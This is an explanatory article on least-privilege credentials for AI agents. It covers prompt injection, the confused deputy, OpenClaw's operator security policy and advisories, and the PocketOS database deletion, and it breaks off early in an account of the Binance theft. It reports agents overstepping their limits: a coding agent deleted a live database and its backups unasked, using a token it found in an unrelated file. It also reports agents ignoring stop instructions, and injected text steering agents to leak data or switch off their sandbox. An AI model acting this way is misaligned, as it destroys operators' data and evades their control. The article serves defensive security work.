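# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents and the operator's responsibility for packages and network settings

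## Agents, credentials, packages and approval settings

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out with ordinary programs, called tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a mail client. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task that a person has stated in everyday language. A mistaken agent may delete a file before anyone reads its answer, whereas a mistaken chatbot only displays text that somebody would have to act on.

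The person or organisation that sets up an agent chooses the accounts it uses, the third-party packages it loads, the network addresses its machine can contact and the actions that need a person's approval. Each choice limits the harm the agent can do if it makes a mistake or is manipulated. Most of the ideas behind these limits are decades older than language models, though agents make them harder to apply in some unusual ways.

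### How an agent carries out one action

Suppose a small software company uses an agent for customer support. The agent reads each new support ticket, looks up the customer's earlier tickets and drafts a reply, which an employee checks and sends. To read a ticket, the agent software first gives the model a description of the task and a list of the available tools. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and the details it needs, in this case the ticket number. The call has no effect outside the model until the surrounding software reads it and runs the matching program, which sends a request to the help-desk service. The service returns the ticket, the software adds its text to the model's input, and the model produces the next call.

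The help-desk service has no information about the model or its reasons. It accepts the request because it comes with a credential, which is anything that proves the right to use a system, such as a password, a key or a logged-in browser session. Agents often use tokens, which are strings that a program presents to a service in place of a password. A token's scope is the list of actions and resources it permits. The company's token might allow the agent to read tickets and save drafts, but not to send mail or delete customer records.

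*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents' requests get permission. It notes that a service accepts a plain key from whoever holds it, and cannot tell the intended agent from one that an attacker has taken over. The paper summarizes the model's role as "the model proposes". A model's choice of a tool is not permission to use it, so another part of the system has to decide whether the action may go ahead.

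Several parties are involved in that one request. The model developer trained the model, the agent developer wrote the program that runs the loop, and the end user types the task. The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the agent, and therefore gives it credentials. Surapani and colleagues place the operator in a separate layer between the user and the agent, responsible for selecting tools, setting policy and issuing credentials. In the support example, the company is the operator and its support staff are the users. The customers are neither, although they write most of what the agent reads. A programmer who installs a coding agent on a laptop is both operator and user.

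*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the duties along similar lines. It recommends that agent developers build checks that run before a tool does, and that cloud platforms supply isolated environments. Deployers (its term for operators) should fit the agent's permissions to their own setting and prevent it from having excessive access to the machine it runs on.

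### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard rule for how much access an operator should grant is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 tutorial on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that the rule limits the damage from accidents and errors, though it does not prevent them, and that it shortens the investigation afterwards because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) spell out that a right needed for one action should also lapse when that action is over. Permission that stays valid between tasks until someone removes it is called standing access.

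This kind of damage can happen without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes four coding agents that were given the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish. Three of the agents deleted another file, an old backup of credentials. They could not have made this mistake without permission to delete that file.

A program can also do harm with privileges it properly holds. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on its computers. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system folder and gave it permission to write there so that it could record statistics. The billing records were in the same folder. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no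 permission to write in that folder, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy could not attribute the fault to any line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the company gave the compiler a second source of authority. The compiler "serves two masters", the user who runs it and the company that installed it, but it had no way to specify whose authority it was using to open a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wanted output in the billing file would have had to supply a capability for it, which the user did not have.

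Writers on agents use Hardy's term in a narrow and a wide sense. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) stays close to the original, with an example in which an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent that does for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the list. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the wide sense, in which an outsider with no account on the system can plant text that gets an agent to use its legitimate authority for the outsider's ends.

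### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model obeys. Any customer of the support company could put a similar line in a ticket.

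The post's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can now reliably prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. A language model can't separate them, because it receives the operator's instructions and the customer's ticket as one run of text and predicts what should follow. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Filters and special training can make a planted instruction less likely to work, but an attacker can reword it in endless ways.

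Developers also could not make agents ignore every instruction they come across, because agents have to follow some of them, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. An agent follows the instructions in a tool's documentation to use the tool, and it may need to follow a reference in one bug report to read another.

Any agent with credentials could become a confused deputy, and the problem is harder to fix in an agent than in the compiler. Hardy could redesign the system so that each request carried the right authority. A language model has no comparable place for a fix, which is why David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The post also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those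 of a given party while it processes that party's text. Applied strictly, this rule would let the support agent see only what the customer who wrote the ticket could see.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May (CISA, 2026). According to the trade publication TechInformed, the guidance describes a confused-deputy scenario and warns that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

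### Why least privilege is harder for agents

A phone app's developer can list the permissions the app needs, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed code to check. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs only to read. Nobody could have listed either set of permissions before the request arrived.

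Operators often give an agent one broad grant that covers every likely task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. One older type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two tools, both read-only. The paper cites a report that an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories into public view. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented that, but it would also have blocked the user's next job, repairing a failed build.

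Excess permissions predate AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. An ordinary script leaves most of its extra permissions unused because it performs the same steps each time. But a single sentence in a document an agent reads may be enough to make the agent use them.

People who give agents tasks are seldom security experts and rarely think about permissions. A colleague would understand "Triage these tickets", but as Surapani and colleagues observe, the request states a goal and leaves out everything a machine could check, such as which tickets, which changes, which recipients and until when. A token's scope doesn't supply these details. For example, a scope for sending email usually can't specify the purpose of the message or who may receive it. *SkillScope* (2026) adds that the same action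 can be proper in one task and excessive in another. Sending a report to an outside server is fine if the user asked for that.

The evidence so far suggests that models can't reliably work out their own permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that coding agents frequently left out permissions a task needed and included others it did not when tested on AuthBench, a test by Yan and colleagues. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents based on many mainstream models pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, though the tests were simulated and offered simpler choices than a real workplace does. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found, in tests on eight models, that stating each tool's privilege in its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. When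 the researchers added an instruction to prefer low privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of the scenarios safely, up from 18.8%.

It is easier to fit permissions to each task for an agent than for an employee. Companies grant employees permissions by job role because no one could issue new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can compute the permissions when someone assigns the task. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. The argument seems right, but it depends on the software interpreting the task correctly, and the AuthBench results are a reason for caution if that software is itself a language model. Standards bodies and researchers are working on agent identities and narrower tokens that could carry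 such permissions.

### Four limits on the support agent

Suppose a ticket contains a planted instruction to collect other customers' tickets and send them to an outside address, and the model follows it.

An agent's credentials determine what data it can collect. If the operator gives it an administrator's login, it can read every ticket and perhaps the billing records too, but it can collect very little with a token that covers only the customer whose ticket is open.

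A package is third-party code or instructions added to an agent, and it shares the agent's access. The term covers plugins, software libraries and two newer forms, skills and MCP servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to such programs. Suppose the company adds a malicious translation package. Its author doesn't need to plant a ticket, because the package may be able to copy the agent's token directly. Legitimate packages matter too. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved for one purpose gains new powers whenever someone adds a tool or a provider changes a tool's description, even though the operator has not changed the agent's own code.

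Network access determines where the collected tickets can go. An operator can restrict egress, the network traffic leaving the agent's machine, by running the agent in a sandbox. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the program tries. It usually restricts egress with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and blocks all others. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same approach in 1975 because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something useful, which people notice quickly, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can stay open for a long time. If the allowlist holds only the help desk, the agent cannot send tickets to a stranger's server, but it can still paste another customer's details into a draft reply, since that traffic goes to the help desk.

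The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it may do, from its autonomy, how far it decides when and how to do them. Credentials, packages and network access set the action-space, while approvals set the autonomy. An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it, and automatic approval lets some or all actions go ahead without one. The staff member who reads each draft before sending it does the same check by hand, and may well spot a stranger's details. But nobody sees the tickets the agent read to write the draft, and a package that copies a token in the background produces no draft to inspect.

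Parkinson and colleagues use the existing term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The danger comes from having all three, so removing any one helps. The support company cannot remove the untrusted content, because the agent's whole job is to read customers' messages. It can limit the agent's access to private data through its credentials, and limit external communication through network settings and approvals. A package that brings its own credentials or connection can loosen either limit again.

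## What OpenClaw's security policy asks of its operators

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. It gained over 100,000 stars on GitHub in five days, according to *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), a report by the security company Oasis Security. Its main component is the gateway, a program that holds the credentials and settings, passes chat messages to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The gateway can also run commands on other devices the operator has paired with it.

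A company that hosts an assistant for its customers looks after the machine, the updates and much of the security. The operator of a self-hosted agent is responsible for that work, as Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) points out to companies trying out OpenClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers describe what they expect of operators in a security policy and many documentation pages.

### Who may give the agent orders

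OpenClaw's maintainers support one "trust boundary" per gateway, which the *Security trust model* defines as a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares the full authority of its tools. If a company's agent can open the payroll folder, a freelancer added to the chat can ask it to do so. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate operating-system accounts.

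The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security* page still described a personal assistant for a single user. By September, the maintainers had extended that boundary to teams, but the program does little to protect team members from one another. Unless the operator changes a setting, any agent running outside a sandbox can read every conversation on the gateway, including other users' conversations. The operator can assign roles to teammates, but the maintainers describe these as "collaboration guardrails", not isolation. Anyone who holds the gateway's shared password or token has full operator rights, and a program that calls the gateway over the web can't limit those rights by requesting a smaller scope.

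Most chat channels send an unknown sender a pairing code and do not pass the message to the model, and groups must be on an allowlist. The maintainers write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They advise operators to decide who can talk to the agent, then to limit where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated.

### Commands and the sandbox

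By default, the gateway runs commands directly on the operator's machine, outside any sandbox and without approval prompts. The maintainers call the missing prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because they assume the personal assistant is used by one trusted operator. A manipulated model therefore starts with the same access to files and programs as the user account that runs the gateway.

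OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that sandboxing is off by default. It was also off by default in an earlier version of the policy, but operators could more easily miss this because the setting for where commands run defaulted to "sandbox", even though the gateway ran them on the host machine if no sandbox was active. The default is now "auto", and a command that explicitly requires a sandbox fails if none is active.

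The sandbox is fairly strict once an operator switches it on. It is usually a container, an isolated environment that shares the host's operating system. The standard container has no network access, no administrator rights, and a read-only system disk. The agent also can't access its ordinary working folder until the operator allows it. These restrictions would block many attacks, but also much of what people install a personal assistant to do.

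### Plugins as trusted code

Plugins run inside the gateway's process with the same rights as the gateway, so the sandbox does not contain them. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* asks operators to install plugins only from sources they trust, keep an explicit allowlist, pin exact versions, and inspect the unpacked code before enabling a plugin. Skill folders need similar care because the gateway loads an edited skill on the agent's next turn, so anyone who can write to the folder can change the agent's instructions.

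The maintainers apply the same view to bug reports. Under a later version of OpenClaw's policy, a plugin that reads files or runs commands on the host is behaving as expected. A researcher who reports a malicious plugin has to show that it got past a boundary, for example by loading without permission.

OpenClaw gives operators only limited help with the review. It warns before installing a plugin from a new outside source but treats ClawHub, the project's public registry, as trusted, where researchers had found malicious skills by February 2026. It has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code during installation. Operators who want one have to supply and connect their own checking program, which can allow, flag or block each plugin and skill, including those from ClawHub.

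### Prompt injection and the agent's own settings

In early February 2026, OpenClaw's policy put all prompt injection attacks out of scope, so the maintainers would not treat them as vulnerabilities. The later policy excludes only attacks that rely on prompt injection alone. The maintainers close a report without action if a planted email makes the agent delete files it already has permission to delete, but the report is in scope if the email gets the agent past a sandbox, a login check or a tool restriction.

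There is a reasonable case for this rule. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as the National Cyber Security Centre's post argued, so maintainers can repair a broken boundary but have nothing specific to repair when a report shows only that someone fooled the model. But the default installation has few boundaries around the agent's commands. An attacker who plants an instruction there may not need to bypass anything, and the policy then doesn't cover the resulting harm.

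Two advisories from spring 2026 concern a boundary that did exist. The agent had a tool for changing the gateway's settings, and a guard was supposed to stop the model from changing those reserved for the operator. The guard blocked only the changes on a denylist. The 25 April entry in GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) names several settings missing from that list, including the sandbox policy, the choice of enabled plugins and the gateway's login protection. A model following a planted instruction could have changed any of them. The maintainers rated the flaw medium severity and extended the list in version 2026.4.20.

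In version 2026.4.23, the maintainers replaced the denylist with an allowlist that let the agent change only a few settings for prompts, models and group mentions. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), which the GitHub Advisory Database published on 5 May as GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, explains that the denylist was maintained by hand and had fallen behind as the program gained settings. The gaps affected command execution, network proxies and credential forwarding, and a harmful change could survive a restart. This time the maintainers rated the flaw high severity.

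An operator could have avoided this by denying the agent the settings tool, as the current documentation recommends for any agent that handles untrusted content. But an operator who had turned on the sandbox and relied on the guard to keep it on had no obvious way to know that the agent could turn it off.

The settings tool can no longer write settings. An agent now requests changes through a separate tool that accepts only defined kinds of operation and checks the agent's permissions. Agents in restricted modes also need a person's consent, but in the default mode, called Full Access, permitted changes still go ahead without an approval prompt. Protection in the default mode therefore depends on which operations the maintainers permit.

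### Connections to the gateway

On an ordinary computer, the gateway by default accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. Oasis Security reported in February 2026 that a malicious web page could still connect through the operator's ordinary browser, because the browser was running on that machine. The gateway set no limit on wrong passwords from local connections and approved new devices on them automatically, so a page could take full control of the agent if the operator had chosen a guessable password. The operator only had to open the page, without installing a plugin or clicking anything on it.

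The maintainers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. An operator who had followed the documentation by keeping the gateway local and setting a password was still vulnerable. A long random token would probably have defeated the guessing, but it would not have helped against another flaw disclosed that month, which let a malicious page steal the token and then switch off safety controls. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that this second flaw also exposed gateways restricted to local connections. The maintainers had fixed it in version 2026.1.29, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks.

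The gateway now delays repeated wrong guesses from the same machine and applies stricter limits to attempts from web pages. New installations generate a token, and the gateway will not start with a blank one. It still automatically approves new devices that connect directly from the same machine, and the maintainers now tell operators to treat the ability to connect locally as its own trust boundary.

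Containers are an exception to the local-only default. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* page did not mention this exception in September 2026, but according to its October text, a gateway in a container listens on all of the container's network interfaces by default so that port forwarding works. The gateway will not start in this mode without a password or another form of authentication, but an operator who moves it into a container for safety may still have to check who can connect to it.

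### The browser and private network addresses

OpenClaw can give the model a real browser. If that browser is already logged in to a mail account or a bank, the agent can act there as the account's owner. The maintainers therefore treat remote control of the browser as "operator access" to everything the browser profile can reach. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* recommends a separate profile for the agent, without the operator's synchronised data or password manager. The standard profile is separate, but an operator can instead connect the agent to a personal Chrome browser through an extension. New connections come with a recommendation to share all ordinary tabs, while older connections remain limited to tabs the operator selected.

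A browser on the operator's machine can also reach addresses that outsiders cannot, such as a router's control page or a company's internal database. Some of these services require no password because their owners assume that anyone on the network belongs there. An agent that has a browser and reads text from strangers is an obvious target for server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets a machine inside the network to request such an address.

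OpenClaw's browser now blocks private addresses by default. Earlier versions allowed them, and GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists this as a vulnerability in an entry dated 17 April. An operator who needs the agent to use one internal site can add that site's name to an allowlist and keep the general block, which is better than opening the whole private network.

The block has gaps even if the operator doesn't change it. It checks requests inside the browser, and the maintainers warn that some redirects, pop-up windows and background traffic can bypass it. A July advisory in the GitLab Advisory Database described another gap that let a caller reuse a tab already open at a blocked address. To prevent all access to blocked addresses, the operator has to set up an egress restriction outside the browser.

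Several other settings loosen the protection of the network or the browser. The maintainers begin the names of many risky ones with "dangerously".

| Setting | Default | What a looser value exposes |
|---|---|---|
| `browser.ssrfPolicy.dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork` | Off | Internal sites and devices, to the agent's browser |
| `channels.telegram.network.dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork` | Off | Private addresses, to the Telegram channel's connections |
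| `gateway.bind` | Same machine only, except in containers | The gateway, to other computers that can reach it |
| `gateway.tailscale.mode`, set to Funnel | Off | The gateway, to the public internet |
| `gateway.controlUi.allowedOrigins`, set to `*` | The gateway's configured address | The control panel, to connections from pages on any website |
| `gateway.controlUi.dangerouslyAllowHostHeaderOriginFallback` | Off | The control panel, to a hostile site that disguises itself as a local address |
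| `sandbox.docker.network`, set to `host` | No network | The host machine's network, to commands in the sandbox |
| `dangerouslyAllowContainerNamespaceJoin` | Off | Another container's network, to commands in the sandbox |
| `browser.extensionRelay.allowLegacyAuth` | On during a migration period | The browser connection, to programs using older login methods |
| `tools.message.crossContext.allowAcrossProviders` | On | Other chat services, to messages from an agent working in one of them |

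The last setting is easy to overlook because it involves no browser or open port. An agent that reads a planted instruction in one chat service could send private text through another, using a connection the operator set up for ordinary messages. According to the documentation, upgrades turn this permission on unless the operator has explicitly denied it.

### The security audit

OpenClaw includes a command, `openclaw security audit`, that looks for risky settings. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends using it after every settings change and before opening the gateway to a network. The audit checks whether strangers can reach the agent and, if so, what its tools could do. It also checks network exposure, browser control, file permissions and plugins that load without an allowlist. Some checks find settings that contradict each other, such as a sandbox that is configured but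 never switched on. *Security audit checks* lists more than a hundred entries, each graded as information, a warning or a critical finding.

The maintainers give an order for fixing what the audit finds:

1. Where an agent with tools is open to strangers, restrict private messages and groups, then tighten the tools and the sandbox.
2. Close any exposure to the public internet or the local network immediately.
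3. Restrict remote browser control as strictly as operator access.
4. Stop other users of the machine from reading settings and credentials.
5. Remove plugins that the operator does not explicitly trust.
6. Choose a recent model with better resistance to planted instructions.

OpenClaw's security policy asks operators to secure open chats first, because anyone who can send a message can exploit them. The choice of model comes last, because a better model makes manipulation less likely but doesn't prevent it.

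An automatic repair option, `--fix`, only replaces open group access with allowlists and tightens file permissions. The operator must correct the rest by hand. A deeper scan examines the code of plugins and skills, but it reads at most 500 source files in each and skips any file larger than one mebibyte. It warns when it reaches the file limit, and the operator must then review the remaining files.

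Operators can also hide findings they have decided to accept. The audit always shows a notice when findings are hidden. Agents need approval to run commands that hide findings, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, this requirement does not apply under the default settings, which let commands run with full access and without approval prompts. An operator who relies on the audit should therefore check for the notice as well as the warnings.

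### Microsoft's stricter advice

OpenClaw's maintainers assume that a trusted operator runs the assistant on a personal machine. Microsoft's security researchers started from a different assumption in their advice of 19 February 2026. They told companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and not to run it on an ordinary personal or work computer. They added that the right decision for most environments may be not to install it.

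A company that still wants to test OpenClaw should put it on a separate computer or a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The agent should have its own accounts and tokens, without administrator rights, and work only with data whose loss would do no serious harm. Microsoft also recommends limiting outbound traffic to known destinations and replacing the credentials regularly.

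The researchers expected some attacks to succeed anyway. They advised companies to check the agent's saved instructions for rules they had not added, and to rebuild the whole environment regularly and after any suspicious behaviour. A backup of the agent's working folder leaves out its credentials, but a backup of the entire OpenClaw folder includes them, so it needs more protection.

Microsoft sells many of the monitoring products that its post recommends, but its central advice, to isolate the agent, can be followed without them. Isolation would also have limited the damage from the gateway flaws, because a website that took over the agent would have gained the agent's own accounts and test data, not the operator's mail and files. But an assistant without access to private data can't manage someone's real inbox or calendar.

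### Whether ordinary users can meet these duties

Critics object that many of OpenClaw's users can't do what the policy requires. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News wrote that hundreds of thousands of people were using OpenClaw without understanding the security consequences. *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, from the security company Sophos, argues that even organisations with deep experience of AI and security would struggle to configure OpenClaw safely. A case study from Singapore's IMDA warns that the built-in controls are limited and that users must be ready to add their own.

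One user's experience suggests that people can easily mistake an instruction for a control. Willison (2026) quotes Summer Yue, who asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost the instruction. The agent then carried on despite repeated requests to stop. A read-only credential would have prevented any deletion, even after the instruction was lost.

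The maintainers have never claimed that the program suits everyone. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) page stated in January that no setup was "perfectly secure". Conscia reports that one maintainer warned on the project's chat server that, for anyone who can't use a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". The warning is honest, but it doesn't help the people who installed the program anyway.

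The tone of OpenClaw's *Security* page had changed by late November. The current version describes the defaults as "conservative" and says operators who keep them are "in good shape". That is largely true of the defaults for who can contact the agent, but much less true of those for what it can do afterwards, since a web page or email from a stranger can influence a model whose commands run without a sandbox and without asking for approval.

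The maintainers have taken over some of the operator's work. A user who updates the program now gets the block on private addresses and the limits on password guessing without having to understand either. Other changes have given the operator more to do, especially the permission to send messages across chat services and the default that makes the program listen more widely on the network in containers. The sandbox is still the hardest default to change for the benefit of lay users, because its standard form cuts the agent off from the network and from its own working folder, and someone has to decide which access to restore.

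## Leftover tokens at PocketOS and Binance

An agent that runs commands directly on a computer can usually read most of its files, including those that hold credentials for other jobs. An attacker who takes over the computer can read them too. In April 2026, a coding agent used a token it found in such a file to delete the main database of PocketOS, a small software company. In October, thieves used credentials stolen from an engineer to take about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

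### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them.

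PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. A single request to Railway then deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the live database and backups it held.

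On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer firms had no account in the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

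When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a confession because a model asked to account for a mistake writes a plausible explanation from the conversation and may have no reliable access to what produced the action. Still, the explanation fits the known facts.

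### What the token was for

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where people reach a service. The token also allowed every other action in the company's Railway account, including deleting live data. Crane wrote that Railway did not warn of this when it issued the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the token covered the whole account, the widest access Railway offers. Crane had complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", with an administrator's unlimited rights. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also issued tokens for a single workspace or project, and that customers could narrow a project token to one environment. Outside apps could get finer permissions through a separate login system.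 Abdelwahab conceded that the right choice was not obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

Crane and Abdelwahab each seem partly right. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that cover less of an account, but doesn't describe any limits on the actions they permit. A token for staging alone could not have touched the live database. But a company's public web addresses normally belong to its live service, and a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab's list contains no ordinary token like that.

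Another Railway customer, sungkhum, asked on the company's forum whether it would fix the weaknesses that had made the incident worse (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). One reply suggested that anyone who kept live keys out of stray files should be fine, but another said scoped keys would still be welcome.

### Where the backups were

Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself. Its documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane considered the warning buried. Backups stored this way can help if a programmer damages some of the data, but not if someone deletes the volume, which the token gave the agent permission to do.

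Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had been in touch and that the company had recovered the data. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got everything back, but does not say which copy Railway's engineers used. The post adds that the agent's request had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, so they may have survived too.

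PocketOS therefore lost several days of normal business but, in the end, no data. It could not have known this on the Saturday, when its own backup was three months old.

### How the founder and the companies explained it

Crane blamed both suppliers, but Railway more than Cursor, because Railway's design affected every customer with live data there. Railway's API deleted a volume immediately and without confirmation. Crane accused Cursor of marketing safety it did not deliver. Cursor's agent had destroyed a production environment even though the company's documentation described guardrails that could stop actions likely to "alter or destroy production environments".

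Abdelwahab explained that the API had treated the agent like any other program. Automated scripts had always presented a token and received an immediate result. The post attributes the rest of the incident to how agents work: an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift, and it may not recognize that a business depends on the data it is about to delete. Railway still accepted that its product needed to change.

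Crane's post includes Cursor's side only through the company's documentation and an employee's admission about an earlier case. In December 2025, the employee acknowledged "a critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent confirmed the instruction but then ran more commands. One of Cursor's controls had therefore failed before, but Crane does not say whether PocketOS was using Plan Mode in April.

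Crane says much less about PocketOS's part. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises both sides, calling unlimited tokens a terrible idea and asking why PocketOS kept one with its code. Both criticisms seem fair. Railway made the token too powerful and hid the extent of its power, but PocketOS, as the operator, left it where an agent could read it. Amazon's dispute over an outage involving its agent Kiro raises the same question of blame.

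### What would have saved the database

A token that could not delete live data would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent did. If Railway did not offer one that could still manage domains, PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere the agent could not reach, such as on a separate computer. An expiry date would probably have worked too, since nobody was changing a domain that afternoon. The US standards agency NIST is exploring short-lived, narrow tokens as one of several remedies for agents.

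Several more popular remedies would have made no difference. Crane points out that PocketOS was already paying for a flagship model, so the usual advice to buy a better one did not apply. Nobody had attacked the company, so reviewing packages and filtering out planted instructions would not have helped. Restricting the agent's network access might not have worked, because an agent that manages a staging environment at Railway needs to contact Railway, and the deletion request also went to Railway.

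Written rules also failed to prevent the deletion. The agent's instructions told it never to run irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not strictly cover a request to a hosting company, although its purpose was clear. Even a better-worded rule would only have made the deletion less likely. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits have to be in the token system and the API.

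Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. An agent can type a volume's name into a confirmation box as easily as a person can. A text message to the owner's phone would be harder for it to answer, provided it can't read the owner's messages.

Most of Railway's protections against accidental deletion were in the dashboard, where a deleted volume stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway's Guardrails feature lets a team's administrators forbid certain actions, but its two policies at the time covered public web addresses and network proxies, not deletion.

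After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all API deletions and to backups. An agent can still make the same mistake, and the service may still go down. But a company that notices within two days can now undo the deletion itself, and PocketOS noticed almost immediately.

Railway also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and lets the user select which projects the agent can reach. This is safer than keeping a permanent token in a file. But a coding agent that can run commands could still find an old token in a file and contact the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in concluding that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

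### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

Attackers were behind Binance's loss from the start. The exchange published a long report on X on 3 November 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that the intrusion began in June, when an engineer who maintained Binance's wallet systems clicked a malicious search advertisement. The engineer installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program many Mac users rely on to install other software. Markovic (2026) adds in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* that the engineer had been looking for a popular AI coding tool.

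Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and which colleagues worked on the wallets.

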